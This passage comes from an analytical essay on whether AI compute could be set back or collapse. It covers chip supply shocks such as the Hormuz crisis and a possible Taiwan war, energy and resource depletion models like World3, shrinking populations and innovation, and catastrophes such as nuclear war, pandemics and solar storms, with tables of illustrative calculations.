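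The disruption lasted much longer than many people hoped. A ceasefire in April didn't immediately restart shipping, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait, according to Med Device Online's *Hormuz Deal Brings Cautious Relief To Pharma Packaging Supply Chains*. But in October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that the war still had no end in sight. By the end of September, crude oil exports from the Middle East were roughly back to their pre-war level, but LNG and helium exports were not, according to EnterpriseAM's *Hormuz's crude recovery hides a slower one* (2026). Some of Qatar's LNG customers will get no deliveries until November or December. Qatar expects Ras Laffan to take at least three years to return to full operation.

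Chipmakers found other suppliers. Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports fell from nearly 88% to about 30% in the first half of 2026, while the American share rose from under 4% to nearly 60%. South Korea also reduced its dependence on Qatar, from 55% to about 34%. CBS News reports that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began and that spot prices have tripled. South Korea's stocks gave its chipmakers time to switch suppliers, but would have run out by about the end of August without new deliveries.

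There is little direct evidence about what happened inside the fabs. Johnson writes in *The Other Hormuz Shocks* that the industry has so far managed the loss of helium through stockpiles and allocation rather than shutdowns. Johnson is a political commentator, not an industry analyst, but figures on chips and construction agree with this account. Epoch AI's October data show no statistically significant slowdown in chip deliveries, and the biggest American technology companies were still sharply increasing their spending in the third quarter. A long stoppage at Taiwan's or South Korea's leading fabs would almost certainly show in those deliveries.

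Energy prices also stayed within the range that Epoch AI thought chipmakers could bear. In late September European gas cost about $24 per million British thermal units, more than double its pre-war price but far from a tenfold rise. American gas cost about $3. The Financial Times column had predicted that LNG exports would push up American prices, but Epoch AI pointed out that the export terminals were already at full capacity. American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute, therefore avoided the worst of the price rises.

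The optimists were right about AI, at least for the first seven months. The shortages mostly hurt other industries. The LNG shortage shut fertiliser plants and garment factories in South Asia, according to Johnson, and the sulphur shortage has hurt fertiliser producers as far away as Morocco. Helium suppliers are now drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns, and most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. If another disruption came before Qatar recovers, there would be much less spare supply.

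This success is only partly relevant to Taiwan. Helium from Wyoming can replace helium from Qatar, but no other company can immediately supply what TSMC makes. Paying more redirects existing helium supplies, but a destroyed fab takes years to replace at any price. A blockade of Taiwan would also cut off helium, gas and every other import at once. The Hormuz crisis does show that AI companies and their suppliers can get priority in a shortage, which would help them obtain the remaining capacity at Samsung and Intel.

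### Why a setback is more likely than a collapse

A simple way to compare the forecasts is to suppose that no AI chips at all arrive during the gap. The surviving share of today's working compute then depends on the annual failure rate:

| Length of the gap | Compute left if 5% fails each year | If 10% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 92% | 84% |
| 3 years | 86% | 73% |
| 10 years | 60% | 35% |
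| 15 years | 46% | 21% |

Under the milder forecasts, lost growth would matter much more than lost chips. If the stock had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have been nearly five times as large after 20 months and about 18 times as large after three years. But people would keep most of their current compute, and once factories returned to today's output, they could replace three years' worth of lost chips in about six months.

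Even a 15-year gap in supply would leave about a fifth of today's compute at the higher failure rate, or about half if Huawei's output continued unchanged. With no new chips during the gap, the world would then need about a year and a half of deliveries at today's rate to regain its old peak, for a total of roughly 16 and a half years. That is just short of the decades that peak compute requires. A slow restart could easily make the recovery long enough to qualify, because new factories wouldn't reach today's output immediately.

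But 15 years is too pessimistic for a war that destroys Taiwan's chip industry and leaves the rest of the world's mostly intact. ASML would still be making lithography machines in the Netherlands, Intel and Samsung would still have advanced fabs, and TSMC would still have staff and equipment in Arizona. Governments would have military and economic reasons to spend whatever was needed. A severe shortage seems most likely to last roughly three to five years if the fabs were destroyed, and months if a blockade left them intact.

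The war would have to do much more than destroy TSMC to cause a collapse. It might also stop South Korea's and Japan's chip industries for years, or the United States and China might damage each other's factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that such an exchange could leave nobody making chips. Even then, engineers in Europe and elsewhere could start again, unless the war had also destroyed the trade, electricity and institutions they would need.

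## Whether energy and resource decline would end AI

A war would cut the chip supply suddenly. Some writers expect a much slower failure, in which fuels and minerals become so hard to obtain that the world can no longer support its most complicated industries.

They argue that companies drill the easiest oil and mine the richest ore first, so later barrels and tons take more energy, equipment and money. Shortages of fuel and metal also make each other worse, because poorer ore takes more energy to mine, and solar panels, wind turbines and power lines need a lot of metal. Fossil fuels still power most of the mines, ships and furnaces used to produce the alternatives. Higher prices encourage investment at first, but past some point customers can't pay them and the economy shrinks.

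Tom Murphy, a former astrophysicist, holds a broad version of this view. Murphy's *The Ball Comes to Rest* compares modern society to a golf ball hit inside a cluttered room. Nobody can predict the bounces, but the ball will certainly stop. Murphy expects modernity to have mostly stopped within about a century, and thinks the reversal could become evident within decades. He points out that oil discoveries peaked more than fifty years ago and that ore grades have fallen dramatically. He writes, "Loss of modern technological capabilities is not at all a mental stretch".

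John Michael Greer, a writer on peak oil, doubts that large language models, nuclear power or renewable energy can exist without subsidies, according to *De-Industrial Techno-Optimism*, an essay by one of his readers. He expects growing scarcity of basic goods to deprive research in all three of resources. Some people who foresee an energy decline welcome this effect, because a society too poor to build advanced AI would be safe from its dangers.

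### How depletion shrinks industry in World3

The best-known model of such a decline is World3, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome. The model links population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, who updated the book in 2004, say World3 is complex but its basic structure is easy to understand.

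In World3, industry grows as long as investment in new equipment exceeds wear on the old. When resources become scarce, extracting them takes up a larger share of industrial capital, such as machines and factories, which leaves less for farms, services and new factories. Eventually investment no longer covers wear, and industry starts to shrink.

A much simpler model than World3 shows where the turning point comes from. Let x be the share of capital used to obtain resources. Suppose that investment would equal 8% of the capital stock each year if x were zero, and that 5% of the stock wears out. Capital then grows at a yearly rate of

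g = 0.08(1 − x) − 0.05

Industry grows by 2.6% a year if extraction takes 5% of capital, stops growing at 37.5%, and shrinks by 1% a year at 50%. Growth can therefore end before the resource runs out, if extracting it becomes expensive enough.

In World3's "business as usual" scenario, human welfare stops rising around 2020 and collapses from about 2030 because of resource depletion. Doubling the resources leads to a collapse from pollution instead. A third scenario adds exceptionally fast technological progress, whose rising costs eventually cause a moderate decline. Only the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, avoids a decline.

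### How well the model fits the data

Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared these four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food and industrial output. She later published the comparison in a journal as Herrington (2021). The technology scenario was closest to the data, or tied for closest, on seven variables, doubled resources on six, business as usual on four and the stabilized world on three. No scenario was close enough on the other two variables.

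The two scenarios that best fit the data both show growth ending within a few decades, but only one shows a collapse. In a summary for the Club of Rome, Gaya Herrington wrote that it was not yet possible to tell from the data which scenario the world was following, so the decline might be moderate or sharp.

A more basic problem is that, up to the time of the comparison, the four scenarios were almost identical for non-renewable resources and pollution, the two causes of collapse in the model. So although World3 tracked several decades of growth fairly well, the data are not good evidence that its explanation of the coming decline is correct.

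In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues tried to improve the model's fit by selecting 35 parameters that could be adjusted. Their best version reduced the average error by 18% compared with business as usual. In that version, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

The new version fits industry, pollution and services better than the old one, but it fits resources, which cause the collapse, slightly worse. One of its adjusted values puts labour force participation at 102%, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The estimated size of the original resource stock also depended on the search's starting value. These results suggest that the procedure found values that reproduce past curves but may not describe the world.

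Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak can't be relied on, and that the model is valid only until the decline begins, since people would then reorganise the economy. They see signs of a turn in the human development index, which began to fall in 2019, and the education index, which began to fall in 2021. But the Covid-19 pandemic could explain much of these declines, and World3 can't reproduce short crises. Nearly half of their window for the collapse has passed, and AI companies are still rapidly increasing their spending and their stock of chips.

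### Energy return on investment

Energy return on investment is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. If the return is R, 1/R of the gross energy goes to obtaining energy and the rest is available for other uses.

| Energy return | Share spent on obtaining energy | Share left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
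| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | None |

A falling energy return does little harm at first. When it drops from 20 to 10, producing energy uses up only another 5% of society's gross energy, but a drop from 4 to 2 uses up another 25%. A long, slow decline in the return might therefore end in a rapid loss of usable energy. Nebel and colleagues cite a steady fall in oil's energy return as a sign that fossil fuels are being depleted.

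The energy return doesn't determine the total supply, though. If it fell from 20 to 5, producers could keep the same amount of energy available for other uses by raising gross output 19%. That is difficult with a shrinking oil field but much easier with a source that can still expand.

Building replacement energy sources also takes energy, and a solar farm needs most of it before producing any. If a solar farm returns 10 times the energy invested in it over a 25-year life, building it takes the equivalent of 2.5 years of its output. A world that replaced 4% of its energy supply each year would therefore use 10% of the supply for construction for 25 years. If solar farms returned only 5 times the energy invested, construction would use 20%.

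These figures are illustrative, and storage and power lines would add to them. It would be politically hard to give up a tenth of the energy supply while fuel was already getting scarce, so governments might put off the transition until it became even harder. But a society with 80% or 90% of its usual energy could still make chips if it considered them important enough.

### Substitution and the growth of solar power

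The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected to *The Limits to Growth* in the early 1970s because its model, World3, has no price mechanism. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Branderhorst replies that Solow also expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources, but that governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. That is a fair criticism of Solow's political forecast, but it doesn't answer the point about substitution.

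Branderhorst's better reply is that pollution still causes industry to collapse in some World3 scenarios that allow perfect substitution between resources or even an endless supply of them. Cheap substitutes are therefore not enough to prevent collapse if they pollute as much as the resources they replace.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich tested the price argument by betting the economist Julian Simon that five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Ehrlich lost, but Branderhorst notes that he would have won over some other ten-year periods, so the bet is weak evidence for either side. World3 doesn't forecast the prices of particular commodities anyway.

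A more recent criticism appears in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a LessWrong discussion of energy decline. One commenter argues that the scenarios in Branderhorst's comparison leave out the replacement of non-renewable resources with renewable ones, which the commenter considers reasonable for a model from 1972 but not for a comparison made in 2020. The commenter also objects that Branderhorst's count gives carbon dioxide pollution and education spending equal importance, and that her two best-fitting scenarios have completely different assumptions.

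The missing substitution is a serious flaw because solar and wind power are growing. According to the commenter, the world added 632 gigawatts of electricity capacity in one recent year, of which 47 were non-renewable. Solar made up about three-quarters of the rest. If solar panels average 15% of their maximum output and other renewables average 30%, the renewable capacity added that year supplies an average of about 110 gigawatts. This is five times the earlier estimate of 22 gigawatts for all the AI chips running at the end of 2025, including cooling and other overheads.

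Solar output could still grow a lot. China alone claims it can make about a terawatt of panels a year, and the commenter says that waiting lists for grid connections usually limit installation. But the commenter concedes that, for now, an entirely renewable grid would be unrealistically hard and expensive in places without plenty of hydroelectric or geothermal power.

Sunlight also weakens Murphy's comparison with a golf ball. A ball stops because nothing gives it more energy, whereas the Earth receives sunlight continuously. The LessWrong commenter puts the theoretical solar resource at about 170,000 terawatts, compared with total human energy use of less than 20 terawatts. Nobody could capture more than a small fraction of it, but that would be enough.

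Murphy's argument applies better to metals. He says recycling can delay depletion, but not by orders of magnitude. A ton of metal would provide ten tons' worth of use in total if people recovered 90% each time they recycled it (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), and a hundred tons' worth if they recovered 99%. Even 90% recovery could delay shortages for a long time if products lasted for decades, so metals are a more plausible limit over centuries than over the next few decades.

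Peak oil would affect AI mainly through the trucks, ships and mining machines that supply its materials. It is a smaller threat to data centres' electricity, because power stations rarely burn oil and rely more on coal, gas, nuclear and renewable sources.

### Whether AI would be among the first uses to go

The world generates electricity at an average rate of roughly 3,500 gigawatts, so AI's 22 gigawatts is about 0.6% of the total. All data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and store files, probably use about 2%. Existing AI could therefore survive a large fall in the world's electricity supply if its owners could keep the power they use now.

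In a free market, AI data centers could probably outbid many other users for scarce electricity, since an H100 rents for roughly fifteen times the cost of its electricity at American prices. If power prices rose tenfold, the rent would still exceed the electricity cost, although staff and other expenses would take some of the difference. Many factories and households would have to cut back well before prices rose that far.

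This also weakens Greer's claim about subsidies. Investors pay for much of the research and for new data centres, and they might stop in a poorer world. But the owner of a working chip and a finished model can keep running them without investors, as long as customers pay more than the operating costs.

*De-Industrial Techno-Optimism* predicts that developers will make models more efficient once making them bigger is no longer worthwhile, and suggests that people living off the grid could use local models as a store of knowledge. A trillion-parameter model on 16 H100s would need about 22 kilowatts, including overheads. Solar panels with a peak output of 150 kilowatts could supply that on average, but would need batteries for the night. A smaller model could run on a single computer.

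In a severe shortage, however, governments would probably ration electricity rather than leave it to the highest bidder, and voters would rather power heating, hospitals and water pumps than chatbots. AI would be among the first uses to be cut if politicians regarded it as a luxury, but among the last if armies, banks and government offices depended on it. Local opposition is already a problem for the industry. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece, cites a count of 48 data centre projects blocked in 2025.

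Energy limits threaten new AI far more than existing AI. If AI's electricity use doubled every year, it would reach about a fifth of today's world supply in five years. Truthdig cites an estimate that American data centres will need 90 gigawatts of new power by 2030, while the grid is adding only 24. Many developers are building their own gas-fired power stations instead, and some use converted jet engines because turbines are hard to get.

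Truthdig concludes that data centre construction has "slowed to a crawl", partly on the grounds that only 5 of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were under construction. That shortfall may show how unrealistic the plans were, but a slowdown doesn't fit the continued rapid growth in chip deliveries and spending. The immediate bottleneck is the supply of turbines, transformers and grid connections, which can be built in larger numbers, so it isn't evidence that the world is running out of energy.

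### Copper, sulphur and the rest of the economy

A data centre with plenty of electricity still needs materials from mines worldwide. Truthdig compares AI to heavy industry for this reason, and gives an estimate of 30,000 tons of copper for each gigawatt of data centre power. At that rate, building 15 gigawatts a year would take 450,000 tons, or about 2% of the roughly 23 million tons mines produce annually.

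In June 2026 copper was trading near its record closing price, and aluminium had reached a four-year high. Miningmx's *Iran war tightens industrial metals supply outlook* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that prices could stay high for years because the Iran war had added to existing shortages. But AI companies can easily afford to pay more. Even at $15,000 a ton, the copper for a one-gigawatt project would cost $450 million, out of a total of tens of billions.

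The sulphur shortage is a better example of how depletion in one industry could spread to others. Miners use sulphuric acid to dissolve copper and nickel out of some ores. CNA's *Gulf disruption squeezes Indonesia nickel makers' sulphur supply* reported in March 2026 that the Middle East produced about 24% of the world's sulphur. Indonesia, which mines more than half of the world's nickel, bought three-quarters of its sulphur there, and its acid-based refineries typically held one or two months' supply. Copper producers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo imported 1.3–1.4 million tons of sulphur a year, mostly from the Middle East.

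The disruption hurt mining. Truthdig reports that Indonesia cut back its mining of copper, nickel and silver because it lacked sulphur, oil and gas. In September, 金融界's *硫磺价格暴涨137%，霍尔木兹海峡正把冲突成本传导至全球关键矿产* (2026) reported that sulphur prices had risen 137%. It cited the International Energy Agency as saying that sulphuric acid had become the largest operating expense in some critical-mineral projects, ahead of energy.

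Most sulphur is a by-product of oil and gas processing, and helium comes from natural gas. If fossil fuel production declined, both could become scarce even if solar power replaced all the lost energy. This is one of the stronger arguments for a resource limit on AI, because forecasts of energy supply alone don't account for it. There are substitutes, however, such as the sulphuric acid that copper smelters produce as a by-product. According to CNA, a large mining company in Zambia avoided the shortage by using acid from its own smelters. A decline in oil and gas over decades would also give companies much more time to adapt than the sudden closure of a shipping route did.

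AI companies' ability to outbid everybody else for energy has limits. If they bought so much electricity that aluminium smelters closed, they would struggle to get aluminium for new power lines. They also can't take fuel from mines, ships and chemical plants without eventually losing the copper, wafers and gases that these supply. They would have to leave enough energy for a long chain of suppliers, including many with no obvious connection to computers.

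The companies that buy AI chips also depend on the wider economy for their money. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, and Amazon sells goods to hundreds of millions of households. If those customers became much poorer, the companies would have less to spend on chips. Phones, cars and personal computers also help pay for the chip industry, and a fab that lost most of those orders would have to spread its costs over fewer chips. AI spending could replace some of this income, since TSMC's planned investment for 2026 is less than a tenth of what the four largest American buyers planned to spend that year. But those buyers couldn't keep spending at this rate if their own customers could no longer afford to buy from them.

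### How compute would shrink in a slow decline

A gradual decline in industry would take surprisingly long to reduce the amount of working compute. Deliveries over the past year equal about 60% of the current stock. Suppose that they stopped growing now and began to shrink by a fixed percentage each year, while 10% of all chips failed annually. Compute would still grow for years before it peaked:

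| Annual fall in deliveries | Compute peaks after | Size of the peak | Falls below today's level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 years | 3.9 times today's | 70 years |
| 5% | 12 years | 3.4 times | 47 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 2.7 times | 28 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 2.2 times | 17 years |

A steady decline of 3% a year would cut deliveries by about 60% in thirty years, which would be a disaster for most industries. Compute would peak after 15 years but stay above today's level for most of this century. AI progress would slow much sooner, because training runs could no longer grow several-fold a year. Gradual energy and resource decline is therefore a much better reason to expect slow AI progress than to expect the loss of existing AI.

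The weakest assumption in this calculation is that deliveries would shrink smoothly. A chip needs all of its parts, and many suppliers can't operate at a tenth of their usual size. If the only maker of an essential machine or chemical went bankrupt, deliveries could stop even if most of the economy was still working. Customers and governments would have good reason to rescue such a supplier, since its product would be worth far more to them than it cost to make. A rescue would be much harder if dozens of suppliers were failing at once, or if the engineers had left for other work.

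## Whether shrinking populations would stop innovation before advanced AI

Engineers may also become scarce because people are having fewer children. A rich country needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population steady without immigration. South Korea, which makes most of the memory in AI chips, has a rate of around 0.8 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). At that rate, each generation is less than 40% as large as the one before.

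The economist Robin Hanson expects the world's population to shrink and thinks technological progress will then stop for centuries. He thinks the main way to avoid this would be to build cheap human-level AI first.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson sets out the argument in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Ideas get harder to find because people try the easiest ones first, but a richer and more knowledgeable world can pursue more of them. Apart from rare jumps, the world economy has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate. Hanson infers that the two effects cancel out and that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the economy.

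He then assumes that fewer people will mean a smaller economy. If world output fell to 40% of its peak, people would make at most 40% as many innovations a year. Output could eventually fall faster than population, because many industries accept high fixed costs to make each unit cheaply, which only pays if they have enough customers. Chipmaking is an extreme example. Hanson expects people in a shrinking economy to keep patching complicated systems at rising cost or to abandon them. Innovation wouldn't recover until the economy had regained its old size, and might take even longer if the culture of innovation had weakened.

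One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that innovating at 40% of the old rate is a slowdown, not a halt. Hanson later explained that he was comparing new innovation with everything that came before. If the economy shrinks by the same percentage every year, each year's activity becomes a smaller fraction of all past activity, so "halt" describes only the distant end of a gradual decline. Another reader pointed out that Europe had the Renaissance after losing half its population to the Black Death. But that population eventually recovered, so the example is a poor test of what happens when numbers fall for many generations.

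In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the economy grows until population peaks in about 30 years and then shrinks forever. Let D be the economy's doubling time before the peak, H its halving time afterwards, and Y its yearly output at the peak. All later output then adds up to YH/ln 2, which is finite. An economy that kept growing would produce YD(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. The two totals are equal when

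T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses 23.9 years for D, the average since 1980, and assumes that output falls as fast as population:

| Children per woman | Halving time | Innovation left after the peak | Total, including the 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

A year's worth of innovation is the progress that a growing world would make in one year. In the middle case, Hanson's formula still gives 19 years' worth in the first thirty years after the peak. That is a large slowdown, though a research field could advance a lot in that time. (Hanson gives 1.68 children for the last row, but if replacement is 2.1 and a generation is 30 years, that rate would halve the population in about 93 years.)

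### Jones's model of stagnation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a milder conclusion from standard models of economic growth. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the premise that people discover ideas and that everybody can then use them. If A is the stock of ideas and N the population, the idea equation is

growth rate of A = αN^λ A^(−β)

Here α is a constant that sets the general pace of discovery. The exponent λ determines how much adding people speeds up discovery, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows.

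The simplest version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to population. If ideas now grow at a rate g and population shrinks at a rate η, then after t years ideas grow at g·e^(−ηt). Adding up this growth over all future time gives g/η, a finite number, so the stock of ideas levels off at

A* = A₀e^(g/η)

where A₀ is today's stock. If g and η are both 1% a year, the final stock is e, or about 2.7, times today's. People never stop having ideas, but the additions shrink so quickly that their total is limited, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1.

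The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find:

A* = A₀(1 + βg/λη)^(1/β)

Jones uses two pairs of values based on past research: β = 3 with λ = 1, and β = 2 with λ = 3/4. With these values, income per person eventually levels off at 60–90% above today's level. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

The stock of ideas would approach its ceiling slowly. Jones writes that it would take 85–133 years to get halfway, or about 250 years in the simplest version of his model. These figures match his formula only if population falls by 0.5% a year. At 1% a year, the formula gives 49–73 years, or 97 in the simplest version.

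In Jones's model, living standards stagnate at a level above today's, whereas Hanson expects a long halt in innovation, during which people might also lose technology. Discussing Jones's paper, the economist Sam Kortum (2022) wrote that he wasn't sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than people today.

The two disagree partly because Jones's model leaves out the loss of knowledge. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall as the population shrank. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, although Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. The model also has no fixed costs. Income per person never falls in it, but total output, which has to cover the cost of a fab, eventually shrinks almost as fast as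 the population. Jones's model is therefore better evidence about the supply of ideas than about whether a complicated industry could survive.

### More researchers from fewer people

Under either argument, the number of researchers need not fall as soon as the population does. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to better education, better use of talent and a larger share of people doing research. Many potential inventors in China and India, and among women everywhere, have also never had the chance to invent.

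Raising the share of people who do research could help for a long time, though not forever. With β = 3 and λ = 1, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing at 1% a year. If population fell by 1% a year, the share of people doing research would have to rise by about 4% a year. If that share started at one in a hundred, it would pass three in a hundred after thirty years, which seems manageable, but everybody would have to be a researcher after about 115 years. AI companies could keep adding researchers for longer, since they can also recruit from other fields.

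AI could remove the limit by doing the research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation as Jones but counts AI systems as researchers. If AI did as much research as people do and its capacity then doubled, total research effort would rise by half, enough to make up for forty years of decline at 1% a year. AI computing capacity has recently been growing much faster than that, although only part of it does research. According to the paper, adding researchers also eventually helps very little, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

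Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more doubtful. In one of their models, AI makes human researchers more productive, but growth still explodes or collapses depending on whether the population is growing or shrinking. They conclude that AI alone may not be enough to speed up the discovery of ideas indefinitely. But they leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, because they consider it science fiction. Their result therefore applies to AI as a tool, not to the case in which Hanson thinks AI could prevent the pause.

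AI could remain a tool for a long time before it can fully replace people, who would be the bottleneck until then. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that AI cannot yet do "weak links" and argues that growth will accelerate only once AI can do nearly all of them. A world short of technicians would also need machines that could repair pumps and install equipment in fabs.

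### Small groups with large families

The population might not shrink forever, because groups with many children become a larger share of it. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose women have averaged more than seven children each in recent decades. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson predicts that insular communities such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews will repopulate the world after several centuries of economic decline and discard many modern values and innovations.

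As a rough calculation of how long this could take, suppose that eight million of the world's eight billion people belong to such groups and have six children per woman, while everyone else has 1.48. With 30-year generations, the total population would fall for about 125 years, to 2.5 billion, and return to its original level about 195 years from the start. This assumes that the groups maintain their birth rates and that their children stay, though some would probably leave. The calculation also doesn't cover what the groups would choose to make. A community that is small enough to live apart today might become much more interested in engineering once it had a billion members and could no longer buy machines from outsiders.

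### Zeihan on ageing and the chip trade

The geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan expects trouble much sooner, because ageing affects an economy before its population has shrunk much. When the large older generations retire, they stop producing but keep consuming, which leaves too few workers to support everybody. *Dueling Lines*, a post on the forum The Motte, applies this to AI. It argues that ageing could break up world trade, leaving no country able to make enough chips and energy for AGI. It says that if AGI came first, it could do the work of the missing workers and prevent the world economy from breaking up. The post adds that Zeihan doesn't think AI will prevent the chaos.

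The claim about chips has some merit, since a fab depends on machines and materials from several countries. But the link between ageing and the end of trade is weak, because a country short of workers has more reason to import what it can no longer make. Governments might restrict trade for military or political reasons, but they can do that with a young population too. Even if trade broke down, chip production might not stop entirely. Huawei's separate manufacturing chain might continue, although it would be much harder to run without any foreign suppliers.

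A commenter on the post replies that overpopulation once seemed just as inevitable, and that governments haven't seriously tried to raise birth rates. Singapore's experience is discouraging. According to Aris, it has committed close to S$7 billion to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate had already fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025.

The chip industry has so far grown even as populations have aged. The populations of Japan, South Korea and China have already peaked, yet deliveries of AI chips, which depend on Japanese and Korean suppliers, are still growing quickly. A leading fab's engineers are a tiny fraction of the workforce in any of these countries, and high wages could keep attracting new engineers for decades, drawing them away from less profitable industries.

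### Peak population and the speed of AI progress

The United Nations expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then dip to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is still almost a quarter more than in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Population keeps rising for decades after birth rates fall because the large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* explains.

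The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world population will peak much earlier. In an August 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement. They separated the worldwide trend from the individual trends of 236 countries, and found that 219 of the individual trends were falling and none had levelled off. Aris reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

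The earlier date seems the better one to plan for, since the UN has also been revising its figures downwards. It now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade ago, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Hanson's assumption that population will peak in about thirty years is therefore reasonable, even though the official projection puts the peak much later.

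Even the early peak, in 2056, is a long way off by the standards of AI. Epoch AI's slower projection of compute growth puts a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035, two decades earlier. Hanson thinks reaching human-level AI before the pause will be quite a challenge, and that deliberately slowing AI down makes it harder. But his middle estimate leaves 73 years' worth of innovation, longer than the history of the microprocessor. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive vary widely, but a shrinking population could stop innovation first only if AI takes many decades longer than its developers expect.

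AI could also affect fertility. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner argues that it could make fertility almost impossible to predict. Entertainment might make people even less interested in having children, or machines might make raising them much cheaper and more enjoyable. A population forecast for 2100 that leaves out AI is therefore a weak basis for predicting what will happen to AI.

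### A plateau first

If advanced AI didn't arrive in time, population decline would probably lead to a plateau. Researchers would find fewer new methods each year, but the fabs would keep working and people would keep the models they had. In Jones's model, the plateau would last indefinitely.

Compute would shrink slowly. By the 2050s, the chip market may be mature, with deliveries only replacing chips that fail. If 10% of chips failed each year and deliveries then began to fall by 1% a year, the world would take about 80 years to lose half its working compute. This decline would count as peak compute, but efficiency gains of little more than 1% a year would offset it.

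A collapse could follow if the market became too small to sustain an essential supplier, such as ASML. The danger would be greatest after several generations of population decline, when there would be fewer taxpayers to fund a rescue and fewer young engineers to learn the work.

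## Nuclear war, pandemics, grid failure and depression

Population decline would take generations to close a fab. A nuclear war, a pandemic, a solar storm or a depression could close one within days or months, but each does a different kind of damage. A solar storm cuts off electricity and leaves the engineers unharmed. A pandemic does roughly the reverse, while a depression spares people and machines but takes away the money. The durations in this table are rough judgements:

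| Shock | What AI loses | For how long | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the largest nuclear powers | Power, suppliers, staff and trade across much of the Northern Hemisphere | Decades | Collapse, with a retreat for most people |
| Nuclear war between smaller powers | Food imports and trade | Months to years | Setback |
| Pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 | Staff at work, some investment | Months to two years | Slower growth or a short setback |
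| Pandemic that kills a third of people | Staff, power and trade | Years, perhaps decades | Setback, possibly a collapse |
| Severe solar storm | Electricity in some regions | Days to several years | Regional retreat, perhaps a setback |
| Depression or AI investment crash | Investment and chip orders | Three to ten years | Setback or plateau |

### Nuclear war

A nuclear strike could shut down a data centre without hitting it, by destroying the power stations, gas pipelines or cities around it. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China, so a war that disabled everything in both countries would leave about 18%. At recent growth rates, that would set the world's total back by less than two years. Losing the chip suppliers would matter more, because nobody could replace the missing chips.

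Nuclear weapons that explode high above the atmosphere create an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse puts thousands of volts on power lines and other conductors and badly damages grid equipment and control systems, according to *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023). American and Soviet tests in the 1960s demonstrated the effect. It is hard to say how many AI chips would survive, because metal buildings and racks provide some shielding but long cables can carry the pulse inside.

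Famine could do more lasting harm than either. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years if enough of it reached the upper atmosphere. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, Nature Food) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. Researchers disagree mainly about how much soot would rise that high. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot would stay low, where rain removes it, so the cooling would be slight.

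A war between India and Pakistan would destroy hardly any AI compute directly, and neither country makes leading-edge chips. But if the pessimists are right about soot, the war could reduce harvests enough to threaten East Asia's fabs by leaving their workers short of food. Japan and Taiwan grow well under half of the calories they eat. Chipmakers could pay more for helium during the Hormuz crisis, but higher offers might not secure food, because governments that fear famine may ban exports. The fabs would be undamaged, so production could recover as harvests did, and the most likely result is a setback.

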